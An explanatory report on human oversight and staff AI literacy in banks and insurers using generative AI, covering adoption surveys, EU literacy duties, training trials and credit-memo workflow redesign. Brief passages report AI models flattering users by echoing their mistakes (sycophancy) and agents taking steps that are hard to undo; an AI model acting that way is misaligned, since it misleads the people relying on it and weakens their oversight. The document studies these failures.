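# Human oversight and employee AI literacy in financial firms that use generative AI

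## Generative AI in financial firms and the meaning of organisational capability

Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions. Most of the systems that financial firms use for text run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of writing and compose a reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. Banks, insurers and asset managers used AI long before these models appeared, mainly to score loan applicants and flag unusual card payments, tasks where the output is a number or a label. Generative systems return documents that look finished, and much of the work in a financial firm is reading and writing documents.

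An AI agent is a generative AI system that plans and carries out steps itself, using tools and other systems. For example, when a bank has to refresh its file on a corporate client, a chatbot can draft the request for missing papers, while an agent can query the company register, compare the directors' names with those on file, change the record and send the email. An employee can catch a mistake in the chatbot's draft before sending it, but the agent may already have changed the record incorrectly and sent the email by the time anyone checks its work.

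### Three jobs

A bank uses a credit memo to decide whether to lend to a business. The memo describes the borrower, its accounts, how it would repay the loan and what could go wrong. Traditionally, an analyst copies figures from the accounts, calculates ratios and writes the narrative. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a tool for this work in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which it put out for consultation in June. A medium-sized regional bank built the tool for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. It extracts the figures, writes the narrative and flags possible risks, and it cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy, and credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated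 content as valuable reference material. Nearly one extracted item in five may still be wrong, so somebody has to check the memo against the accounts.

Answering a customer involves different steps. When someone asks in the bank's app whether they can repay a mortgage early, the system typically searches the bank's product documents and passes the relevant extracts to the language model with the question. The model then writes an answer from them. Some questions should go to a person instead. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, praised one firm for keeping a live list of signs of vulnerability as an example of good practice. The firm's chatbot uses the list to flag customers who may need a human adviser, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

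Banks also use generative AI to investigate money-laundering alerts, which is less visible to the public. Banks must by law watch for suspicious transactions and report them. Monitoring software compares payments with rules and past patterns and raises alerts, most of which turn out to have innocent explanations. For each alert, an investigator collects the account history, the customer's stated business, links to other accounts and any press coverage, then decides whether to close or escalate it and records the reasons. Older machine learning can rank the alerts by risk, while generative AI does much of the collecting and writing. The Financial Stability Board reports that this saves significant time at medium-sized and large firms, but gives no figures.

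The Board does give figures for a related job at a large international bank, where an agent looks for new scam patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud team approves every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period of 2025. The Board does not say how much of that fall the agent caused, rather than the bank's other work against fraud.

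Insurers and asset managers also use generative AI for their paperwork. One large insurer receives about 4,000 emails a month asking for a quick view on whether it would cover a client. Its system now drafts an assessment for the underwriters in about 45 seconds, whereas an answer used to take one to three business days. Some large asset managers use AI tools to check their marketing material against the rules before it goes out.

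### Hallucination, and why an error costs more in finance

A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported by its sources. Language models generate likely text, so where the source lacks a fact, they can fill the gap with a plausible one. Asked to summarise a borrower's accounts, a model might add that the company has renewed its largest contract, because memos about healthy companies often contain such a sentence. The added sentence would read like the true ones around it.

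Finance, like medicine and aviation, can tolerate fewer false statements than many other trades, partly because customers act on what a bank tells them. A customer wrongly told that early repayment is free may repay and face a charge of thousands of pounds. If a system misreads an applicant's income and their loan is refused, they may never learn why. The Financial Stability Board notes that customers who do not know that AI played a part in a decision cannot easily challenge it.

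Financial firms are also legally responsible for what they tell people and for what they miss. A bank that closes a money-laundering alert based on an invented explanation may have failed to report something it had a duty to report. In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty obliges firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and the FCA applies it to AI tools as it does to staff. The FCA also expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. Four UK regulators stated jointly on 30 October 2026 that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, and guidance from the competition authority says that using an outside supplier does not shift that responsibility. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises both.

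Generative AI also spreads errors faster than employees do. A clerk who misreads a fee table misinforms that afternoon's callers, while a chatbot with the same error repeats it to everyone who asks until somebody notices. Agents make this worse because they may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The Financial Stability Board warns that their actions may be difficult or impossible for people to undo. Firms that rent the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time.

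The Board's June 2026 draft advice on agents included a guideline that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees". According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board dropped the guideline from the final text in October and instead told firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. That seems right, because a manager can usually guess how a new colleague will misunderstand an instruction, but that guess is a poor guide to how an agent will misunderstand it.

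### How many firms use it

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), published in April by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge, is the broadest recent survey of AI use in finance. The centre surveyed 628 organisations operating in 151 jurisdictions between October 2025 and January 2026. Only 352 of them are financial firms, of which 203 are fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 149 are traditional institutions. The rest are 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. Of the financial firms, 71% use generative AI and 52% use agents.

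Both shares include pilots. For agents, 29% of firms were piloting and 23% had gone further. A bank where one team is trying out a drafting tool therefore counts towards the 71% in the same way as a bank that has rebuilt its lending around such a tool. When the Centre asked firms to place themselves on a scale of overall AI adoption, 41% chose "piloting", 26% "scaling" and 14% (48 firms) the top stage, "transforming", at which AI changes the firm's strategy and competitive position. Only 9 of 149 traditional institutions chose the top stage.

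These results are self-reported and participation was voluntary. More than a third of the financial firms have fewer than 50 employees. The Centre distributed the questionnaire through partner organisations, direct contact and LinkedIn, and it warns that firms interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. It also suspects that respondents were often the people championing AI in their firm, who have reason to report success, so if anything 14% looks high. More than half of the firms also said they find the value of AI hard to measure.

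The Bank of England and the FCA published the fourth edition of *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on 26 October, based on a survey of firms that summer. Of the 196 respondents, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024, though Legal 500 cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. Generative AI makes up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, accounted for 17% of reported uses.

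The UK figure for agents is much higher than Cambridge's. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents. Most of these agents make recommendations and leave a person to decide and act, and only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. In Hong Kong, the securities regulator questioned 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026 and found that 30% had agents in their operations and another 25% had pilots, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026). I would not rank countries by the figures of 80%, 52% and 30%, because the samples are small and differ in kind, and what one firm calls an agent another may call a chatbot with search.

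Almost any firm can rent a strong model, so lack of access to the technology is unlikely to be what keeps so many firms short of the top stage. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms run internal workflows on models that outside companies built, and 53% spend less than $100,000 a year on AI. Far fewer firms can get dependable work out of a model than can rent one.

### Organisational capability

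Organisational capability is what a firm can do reliably through its routines, roles and skills, whichever individuals are present. It differs from individual skill, which a bank loses if, for example, the only analyst who knows how to get sound memos from a drafting tool resigns. It also differs from purchased technology, which competitors can buy too.

David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen argued in *Dynamic Capabilities and Strategic Management* (1997) that firms cannot readily buy their most valuable capabilities, because these consist of ways of coordinating work that people in the firm have learned together over years. They used the term "dynamic capabilities" for a firm's ability to build and rearrange such competences as its surroundings change. Teece later divided this ability into sensing a change, seizing the opportunity in it and reconfiguring the firm to suit. He contrasted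 it with "ordinary" capabilities, which let a firm do its present work well.

A bank that handles its money-laundering alerts accurately and on time has an ordinary capability. It needs a dynamic capability when the tool it uses changes, which happens often with generative AI. The Financial Stability Board notes that suppliers may replace the model inside a product without adequate notice. Its final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), adds that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A firm with a dynamic capability notices that the tool's drafts have changed, tests them again and adjusts the work around them.

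Critics have long complained that the concept is circular, because observers credit a firm with dynamic capabilities when it succeeds and then use those capabilities to explain its success. *Dynamic Capabilities: What Are They?* (Eisenhardt and Martin, 2000) partly answered this by treating the capabilities as specific processes that a researcher can look for before knowing how the firm fared. For AI, that means asking about observable things, such as who may stop a tool, how long reviewers get and where their corrections go.

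### A trained analyst in an unchanged bank

Suppose a bank buys a memo-drafting tool and sends a credit analyst on a good course about its weaknesses. Each draft contains 40 figures, and the tool gets 80% of them right, leaving eight wrong. Checking a figure against the accounts takes two minutes, so a full check takes 80 minutes. Her team leader, who has a target to meet, allows 20 minutes per memo. She can therefore check only ten figures and will find, on average, two of the eight errors.

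One of the two errors is serious. The tool has counted the one-off sale of a warehouse as ordinary income, which makes the borrower look able to repay the loan. She corrects her copy, but she has no authority to suspend the tool, and the bank has no channel for sending her correction to the people who maintain it, so a colleague gets the same error the next day with a different borrower. The credit committee still meets once a week, so an application that used to take ten working days, one of them for drafting, now takes a little over nine.

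The course did what it promised, but the bank still lends at nearly the same speed, using memos that contain most of the tool's mistakes. More training would not help much. The employee needs time to check the figures the loan decision depends on, the right to hold a memo back, and a committee that can act on small loans as they arrive.

Firms differ in how far they reorganise around AI. The Financial Stability Board describes some large international groups that have redesigned whole processes around AI, with master classes for directors and "bootcamps" for staff. It describes others that have added AI to existing processes, taught staff the basics and restricted them to specified tools. It does not say which approach has worked better, and the firms that redesigned their processes admit that they struggle to find suitable measures of value.

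### Who answers for what

Financial firms already divide responsibility for risk in a standard way, called the three lines of defence. Business units own the risks their work creates, an independent risk function challenges them, and internal audit checks both. If a firm uses a tool to sort alerts, the team that handles the alerts is responsible for the risk that the tool leads it to close a case it should have escalated. Specialists outside that team test the tool and can object to its use. Auditors examine whether the team followed its own procedure and whether the specialists' tests were adequate.

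The arrangement depends on people in the second and third lines of defence who know enough to object, which is harder to ensure when firms use technology they did not build. In the UK survey, according to Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. For those systems, most relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

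A firm needs five capabilities to get dependable work from generative AI. Economists class spending on them as complementary investment, which covers the training, process changes and controls without which a technology yields little. Staff need AI literacy, the knowledge and judgement to use, check or govern AI in their role. Workflow redesign changes the order, division and ownership of tasks because AI now does some of them. Risk management identifies the AI systems the firm runs and sets controls to match the harm each could do. Human oversight gives people the ability and authority to monitor, correct or stop a system. Finally, the firm needs ways of learning from use, so that an error one analyst finds does not reach another.

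## AI literacy: what staff need to know and whether training works

AI literacy is the easiest of the five capabilities to buy, usually as a course. The term comes from education research. *What is AI Literacy? Competencies and Design Considerations* (2020), by Duri Long and Brian Magerko of the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives the best-known definition, a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it effectively, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. The paper draws on earlier research to list 17 competencies, including recognising when a system uses AI and knowing what AI does well and badly.

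Davy Ng and colleagues sorted AI literacy into four dimensions: understanding AI, using it, evaluating and creating with it, and AI ethics. Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026), in *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, apply these dimensions to employees and distinguish responsible use from frequent use. They consider someone who uses a tool all day without verifying its output to be over-relying on it. The distinction matters in a bank because software logs record how often people use a tool but rarely whether they checked its output.

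Long and Magerko wrote their list for the general public, and it gives an employer little guidance on which staff need to know what. A validator has to know how the firm tests a language model, which a call-centre clerk can do the job well without knowing. A firm therefore has to define literacy for each role.

### What each role needs

The Financial Stability Board recommends basic training for all staff so that they can recognise inappropriate use, errors and odd behaviour in a tool. The training should also help them recognise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Developers, validators, risk managers, auditors and compliance teams also need specialised knowledge, for example about drift, a gradual change in a model's results as its data or surroundings come to differ from what the firm tested. Directors and senior managers need to know enough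 to make informed decisions about risks and opportunities.

In a bank that uses generative AI to draft credit memos and answer customers, those broad headings might correspond to the following abilities, each of which the bank could test.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser or clerk | Tell customers only what the bank's own documents support, and pass on questions the tool handles badly | Supply a fluent, wrong answer about early repayment charges and see whether the clerk looks up the terms |
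| Reviewer | Trace the figures and claims that decide the loan to their source, and hold back a memo that fails | Plant an invented figure in a memo |
| Developer | Measure how often the tool errs and on what, and repeat the measurement after any change to the model or prompt | Ask for the error rate on one-off income, and how the developer knows it |
| Validator | Test the tool independently and find the borrowers for whom it fails | Supply a test report that left out loss-making companies |
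| Auditor | Work out from the records whether reviews really took place | Supply a log in which one person approved 60 memos in an hour |
| Senior manager | Decide where staff may use the tool, pay for the checking, and stop the tool when errors rise | Rehearse a week in which the supplier changes the model without notice |
| Board member | Ask what the bank loses if the tool is wrong, and recognise an answer that avoids the question | Present a proposal that reports time saved and no error rate |

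Reviewing is probably the hardest of these to teach, because the errors come in different forms. If a memo gives a company's profit margin as 14% when the accounts show 11%, the reviewer can recalculate the ratio from the accounts and see the mismatch. An invented claim, such as a contract renewal that never happened, has no matching line in the accounts, so the reviewer has to notice that nothing supports it. Omissions are harder still to catch. If the tool leaves out a lawsuit mentioned in the notes to the accounts, nothing on the page looks wrong, and only someone who has read the notes will notice that it is missing.

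Asking the tool where a figure came from is a weak check. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that language models can give explanations that are inconsistent or do not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that many users do not know this. An AI-literate reviewer therefore opens the source document. The reviewer also needs ordinary expertise that a course on AI will not supply, such as the accounting knowledge that the sale of a warehouse does not count as recurring income.

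The same work suggests giving users reports on how a model can be expected to behave, since a benchmark score means little to most of them. In a bank, for example, that would mean telling analysts that the memo tool misreads about one figure in five and does worst on one-off items. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes doesn't help them decide which figures to check first.

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a brief from the European think tank interface, groups people by how much they deal with AI and how consequential that work is, rather than by job title. The baseline tier covers everyone, including contractors. The operational tier covers people whose work requires them to use AI, and the oversight tier covers those who operate or oversee systems that EU law classes as high-risk. Someone who opens a chatbot now and then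 stays in the baseline tier, but moves to the operational tier once their job depends on it.

Assigning training by tool use works well for clerks and reviewers but less well for directors. A director who never opens the memo tool would get only the baseline training, even though the board decides how much of the bank's lending may depend on that tool. The Financial Stability Board's separate oversight training suits directors better.

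### The European duty

The EU is the first jurisdiction to require AI literacy across the whole economy. Article 4 of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. A bank that uses a vendor's model to draft memos is a deployer. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025), the first version of the article required firms to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. The Act defined literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms, but it did not define "sufficient".

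The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the article with effect from 27 July 2026. Firms must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the preamble, a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level did not suit every kind of firm and created a compliance burden, particularly for smaller ones. The regulation also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of compliance and the board of national AI authorities to recommend common objectives.

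The change is smaller than it may sound, because the first version already asked only for a firm's best efforts and the Commission never demanded certificates. A supervisor can no longer argue that a particular clerk knows too little, but it can still argue that the firm chose its measures carelessly. Firms must take into account their staff's technical knowledge, experience and education, the context in which they use the AI, and the people it affects. A bank that gives call-centre clerks and credit reviewers the same half-hour module would struggle to show that it considered any of these factors.

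Firms show compliance mostly through paperwork. In its note on the amendment, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says that compliance in practice means documenting training and awareness programmes, without certifying individual competence. *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises firms to record each measure's type, content, length and participants, then to evaluate the measures and run refresher training when systems change. Firms need no outside certificate or AI officer. However, the regulator warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, so a good record also serves as a defence.

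The European Commission said in its guidance on the first version that relying on a system's instructions, or asking staff to read them, might be ineffective and insufficient. That advice still makes sense under the new wording. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the Commission expected a programme to at least give a general understanding of AI, take into account whether the firm provides or deploys AI, and address the risks of the systems in use.

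Velasco and colleagues also suggest different evidence for each tier. For the baseline, a record of awareness training is enough. For people who use AI in their jobs, they want records of training on the specific system and a written explanation of how the training fits the role and its risks. For overseers of high-risk systems, they want a documented assessment of competence, repeated at least once a year and whenever the system changes. For the memo tool, the middle tier would require a list of the analysts who use it, the date each took the course on it, and a page explaining why the course concentrates on one-off income. These records would show that the bank had thought about training, but not whether the analysts can now find an error.

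A stricter duty applies to high-risk systems, which include those that score individuals for credit. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight of these systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Omnibus kept this duty but delayed its start for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A bank that scores consumers with AI therefore has about a year to find out whether its overseers are competent, and it needs a way to measure this.

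### Measuring literacy

The cheapest way to measure AI literacy is to ask people to rate their own. A typical questionnaire asks how strongly they agree with statements such as "I can tell when an AI system is wrong". Questionnaires like this are easy to run across tens of thousands of staff, but they measure what people believe about their own abilities.

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) developed the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT), which has 20 multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. In their study of learners, GLAT scores predicted performance on tasks done with generative AI better than self-rated proficiency did.

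*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), which used the test on learners, describes the scoring. The four-option questions cover understanding generative AI, applying it, creating with it and judging its ethics. To remove the benefit of guessing, the score is the number of right answers minus a third of the number of wrong ones. Someone who knows 8 answers and guesses the other 12 will, on average, guess 3 right and 9 wrong. That makes 11 right answers, and subtracting a third of 9 gives 8, the number the person knew.

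Other studies of learners also support using tests rather than self-ratings. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved how students controlled their use of a language model in a science task. Their self-ratings hardly changed and predicted neither their behaviour nor their results. A bank that judged such a workshop only by surveying participants before and after would have concluded that it failed.

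*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people played the part of a language model during its training. The 141 people who did the exercise rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 among 133 people in a comparison group, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. The scale measures how literate people feel, so this result alone does not show whether the exercise improved their actual literacy.

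A bank would still not learn everything it wants to know from a GLAT score. An analyst could answer all 20 questions correctly and still miss the warehouse sale, because the test does not involve reading accounts. Velasco and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that researchers had built the validated AI literacy instruments for students and the general public, and had rarely tested more than their basic validity.

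A work sample tests more directly how well an analyst reviews memos. The bank gives the analyst real memos with known errors inserted, then counts how many errors the analyst finds and how many correct passages the analyst wrongly challenges. The second count is needed because someone who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless as a reviewer. The memos should also change between sittings. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), which sets out a randomised trial of short AI training, tests people before and after with overlapping but not identical material, so that the second score reflects learning rather than recall.

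### What banks count

Few financial firms seem to measure their staff's AI literacy. American Banker's *Banks and credit unions say they're growing more fluent in AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 206 people at banks, credit unions, neobanks (banks without branches) and payments firms in March 2026. It found that 64% considered their organisation at least moderately literate in AI and 33% said its literacy was low, while 75% rated their own department at least moderately literate. Departments may have scored higher because people interested in AI, who work in departments that use it, were more likely to answer, or because people think better of colleagues they know.

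The survey also asked how institutions track literacy, and 27% of respondents said theirs had no metric. Another 23% relied on qualitative efforts, 21% tracked usage and adoption, 14% counted training or certifications and 10% judged informally. Smaller shares tracked productivity or particular tools. Some of the qualitative efforts may include watching staff at work, but none of the categories explicitly includes testing whether staff can catch a mistake, so the 64% figure rests largely on impressions.

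Much of the learning is also informal, with 63% of respondents naming on-the-job learning and informal knowledge sharing as a way their department builds AI skills. Fewer named programmes run with vendors (42%) or formal internal training (35%). On-the-job learning can be excellent when a senior reviewer shows a junior what the tool gets wrong. Vendor programmes have an obvious weakness because a company selling a drafting tool has more reason to teach customers how to use it than when to distrust it.

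Large banks have set up formal programmes. Lloyds Banking Group, a UK bank with 67,000 employees, launched an AI Academy this year. It aims to make every colleague "AI literate" by the end of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Bank to train all staff on artificial intelligence* (2026). Everyone starts with a module on responsible, safe and ethical use, followed by short courses, articles and podcasts. More than 200 senior staff had earlier joined an 80-hour programme on leading with AI. Santander, the Spanish bank, announced mandatory AI training for all staff in 2026.

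The American programmes have concentrated on prompting, or writing instructions for a model. American Banker reports that Citi trains staff to write better prompts for its own generative AI tools. At JPMorgan, Mary Erdoes, who runs the asset and wealth management division, told investors in May 2024 that every new recruit there would receive prompt training.

Lloyds defines an AI-literate colleague as a confident, capable and responsible user. A survey can measure confidence, but capability needs a test, and responsibility shows up, if at all, in what people do when a deadline is close. A bank whose staff have all finished the opening module may still know nothing about their capability or responsibility. Completion figures are useful for identifying staff who have never had any training, which managers often get wrong. Computer Weekly cites a 2025 report by the research firm Forrester in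 which many decision-makers wrongly assumed that their organisation had offered formal AI training. Among employees, 52% in the United States and 39% in Europe said they had received any.

Velasco and colleagues also think most corporate training has the wrong content, because it teaches people to be productive with AI, while the law is about whether they understand how it fails. Someone can become very good at prompting and never learn to recognise a misleading answer. The researchers found no published evidence that any literacy programme, corporate or public, does what Article 4 calls for, and they advise against certificates until someone has a validated way to measure learning. That seems right, though few people have tested workplace programmes, so most of them could be working unnoticed.

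### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested AI training on 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. The study randomly assigned them to three groups: one worked without AI, one had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and one had GPT-4 and a short prompting overview with videos and written examples. Each consultant did one of two tasks.

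The first assignment was to develop ideas for a new shoe and plan its launch, through 18 small tasks that suited the model. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that human graders scored more than 40% higher. The group that also received the prompt-training overview did slightly better on quality than the group with GPT-4 alone, but the rest of the experiment was less favorable to prompt training.

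For the second assignment, the researchers chose a problem they knew GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. The consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands to back, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone suggested the wrong brand, and consultants could find the right one only by reading the interviews carefully. Consultants without AI chose the right brand about 84% of the time. According to MIT Sloan, the rate was 13 percentage points lower for those with GPT-4 alone and 24 points lower for those who also received the training overview.

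Dell'Acqua explained the drop by saying that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The overview made things worse, perhaps by raising the consultants' trust in the model or by helping them get more polished arguments for the wrong brand, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It tested training on how to get good output, not on how to find bad output, so it gives no reason to think that all training backfires.

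The gap between the two AI groups is also less certain than the headline result suggests. The 758 people were split across two assignments and three groups, leaving roughly 125 people in each group for each assignment. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce an 11-point gap between groups of that size about one time in fifteen. The finding that AI users did worse than the group without AI is much more certain.

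GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might well pick the right brand. The study's point was that the boundary of what a model can do is irregular, so two tasks that a person finds similarly difficult can fall on opposite sides of it. Better models can do more, but users still can't see where the boundary is. The bank tool that misreads one figure in five is evidence from 2026 that financial staff still work close to it.

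### Confidence without accuracy

Training can also fail in a less obvious way, by making people overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that took the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

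Aalto University, where Fernandes and several co-authors work, says the researchers offered extra pay for accurate self-estimates, so participants had a reason to estimate carefully. Most rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. They took its answer and moved on, which left them little basis for judging it.

Fernandes and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance on a logic test less accurately. Renstrom (2026), in an essay for the Boston radio station WBUR, describes this as a finding about people with greater technical knowledge, but the study measured literacy with a questionnaire on which people rated their own understanding. People who overrate their grasp of AI may also overrate their test score, and that habit alone could produce the correlation. The study also provides no evidence that teaching people about AI worsens their judgement,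 since none of the participants received training.

Even on the cautious reading, a bank that uses literacy surveys to choose reviewers may choose badly if the surveys pick out the people who are most sure of themselves. Fernandes and colleagues also found that people using AI overestimated their performance by much the same amount across the range of ability, whereas without AI the weakest performers on such tests typically overrate themselves most. A manager therefore could not expect to find the problem only among weak staff.

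### Trials since 2025

Randomised trials of AI training in real workplaces are rare. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports the one closest to a bank's situation. Microsoft researchers ran the trial with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., 46 of them in finance, legal and risk jobs. Everyone had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The researchers matched employees into 194 pairs and assigned half the pairs to each of two versions of a training day.

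For the individual task, one group received standard instruction in Copilot's features and basic prompting. The other group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", like a smart intern who needs context and then feedback, and practised going back and forth with it. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at Gap, covering privacy, jobs and energy use. A language model graded the documents, and human raters checked a sample. The thought-partner training was associated with higher quality among the best documents.

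That result is weak evidence. The whole standard group attended in the morning and the thought-partner group in the afternoon, so the time of day could explain the difference. The analysis covers 210 documents from 388 people, and the two groups submitted documents at different rates. The afternoon group had also just come from a paired exercise that went badly. It required partners to meet by video, talk through the plan and have Copilot draft from the transcript, but 77 people could not connect with their partner. Pairs assigned this protocol produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who could work as they liked. The authors acknowledge most of these problems.

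For a bank, the trial's larger limitation is what it measured. Both groups had training, so it cannot show how much training helps compared with no training. The documents also had no planted errors and no right answer, whereas a credit memo contains figures that are either right or wrong. A warm, iterative conversation with the tool might improve the memo's prose without correcting the profit figure.

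Recent experiments outside the workplace suggest that the content of the instruction matters a good deal. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a language model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that people can prompt such models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in belief by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points, and did not significantly reduce general trust in generative AI.

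The warning was brief and named one specific failure, while the overview at the Boston Consulting Group was longer and taught general technique. A bank could easily copy the warning by putting a line above each draft memo, such as "this tool often counts one-off sales as regular income". It is uncertain whether that would work, because Orchinik and Rand studied political conversation over a single sitting, and an analyst who sees the same line 30 times a week will probably stop reading it.

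In another trial, reported in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, consulted an AI assistant, and then ranked the items again. An AI literacy lesson had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final rankings. People who began with better rankings tended to finish with better ones, and they also received better advice. The more of a user's own mistakes the assistant repeated, the worse its advice was. This tendency of models to agree with the user is called sycophancy.

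The same mechanism applies to lending. An analyst who asks for a memo on "this solid, growing borrower" may get a draft built around that opinion, which then looks like independent support for it. A course can warn about this, but the trial suggests that subject knowledge protected people more than AI knowledge did. This is a reason to spend part of the AI training budget for reviewers on credit skills.

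### A trial that a bank could run

These studies do not show whether a course makes a bank's reviewers better at finding errors in its own documents, which is what matters most to the bank. A large bank could find out more easily than a university could, because it trains thousands of people in the same job and cannot train them all in the same week. It could compare reviewers who have taken the course with those still waiting to take it.

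Suppose a bank has 400 credit reviewers. It randomly picks 200 to take the course in March, and the other 200 take it in May. In April all 400 check the same ten memos, which are sound except for 20 planted errors. The bank compares how many errors each group found, how many sound passages it wrongly challenged and how long it took. The bank could also split the March group, teaching one half prompting and the other half the tool's known errors, to test whether what the overview taught caused the problem at the Boston Consulting Group. The groups would then be smaller, so only a fairly large difference between the courses would be clear.

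The reviewers would check more carefully than usual because they would know they were being tested. Planting a few errors in ordinary work would give a more accurate figure, provided somebody removes them before the memo reaches the credit committee. A second round six months later would show how much of the benefit had lasted. If the trained and untrained groups score the same, the bank can drop the course and spend the money on longer review time.

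## Redesigning workflows around generative AI

Longer reviews take time from other work, so a bank cannot get them by telling reviewers to be thorough without changing the rest of the workflow. Workflow redesign is easiest to follow in a single process, from a customer's loan application to the signed loan.

### A credit memo before the tool

A hypothetical bank writes 2,000 credit memos a month on small-business loan applications. It has 100 analysts in ten regional teams, and each analyst writes one memo per working day. An application takes ten working days. The relationship manager, who looks after the customer, takes three days to obtain the accounts, tax returns and bank statements. An analyst then spends a day copying about 40 figures, calculating ratios and writing the narrative. The memo spends a day and a half with the team leader, then waits an average of two and a half days for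 the regional credit committee, which meets weekly. Preparing the loan agreement takes the last two days.

Each committee gets about 50 memos a week. A four-hour meeting leaves under five minutes for each, which is too little time to check a set of accounts. The committee therefore relies on the team leader, who reads ten memos a day and relies in turn on the analyst. The analyst has read the accounts because they have to copy 40 figures by hand. The bank never listed this copying as a control, but its other controls depend on it.

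### Adding the tool and changing nothing else

The bank now buys a drafting tool like the one at the regional bank in the Financial Stability Board's report, which takes 15 minutes per draft. Analysts have 20 minutes to check each draft and, like the trained analyst in the earlier example, catch on average two of the eight wrong figures in it. At 2,000 memos a month, about 12,000 wrong figures reach the team leaders.

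The team leaders are likely to miss errors in the model's drafts because they have learned to look for signs of a tired analyst, such as a transposed digit or a paragraph that stops halfway, and the drafts rarely have any. The committee still assumes that somebody has read the accounts closely, although nobody now does.

The customer still waits over nine days, while the analysts seem to have almost nothing to do. At 35 minutes each, 2,000 memos a month take fewer than 1,200 hours, the work of about eight people. A manager with a savings target may cut staff on that basis. If so, the 20-minute check becomes permanent, because the people who could have done a longer one have left.

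### Judging each task

A bank starts a redesign by listing the work its staff do, including undocumented work such as reading a document while copying from it. For each task, the bank asks how serious a mistake would be and how easily someone could spot it.

| Task | Cost of a mistake | Ease of checking | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice missing papers | Low, a day's delay | Easy | Model |
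| Extract the figures | High | Easy, by comparing each with its source page | Model, then the analyst checks all 40 |
| Calculate the ratios | High | Easy | Ordinary software, from the checked figures |
| Describe the business | Usually low | Fairly easy if each claim links to a source | Model, then the analyst checks |
| Find bad news in the notes to the accounts | High | Hard, because an omission leaves no trace | Analyst |
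| Judge whether the borrower can repay | High | Hard, because the answer may take years to appear | Analyst or senior credit officer |
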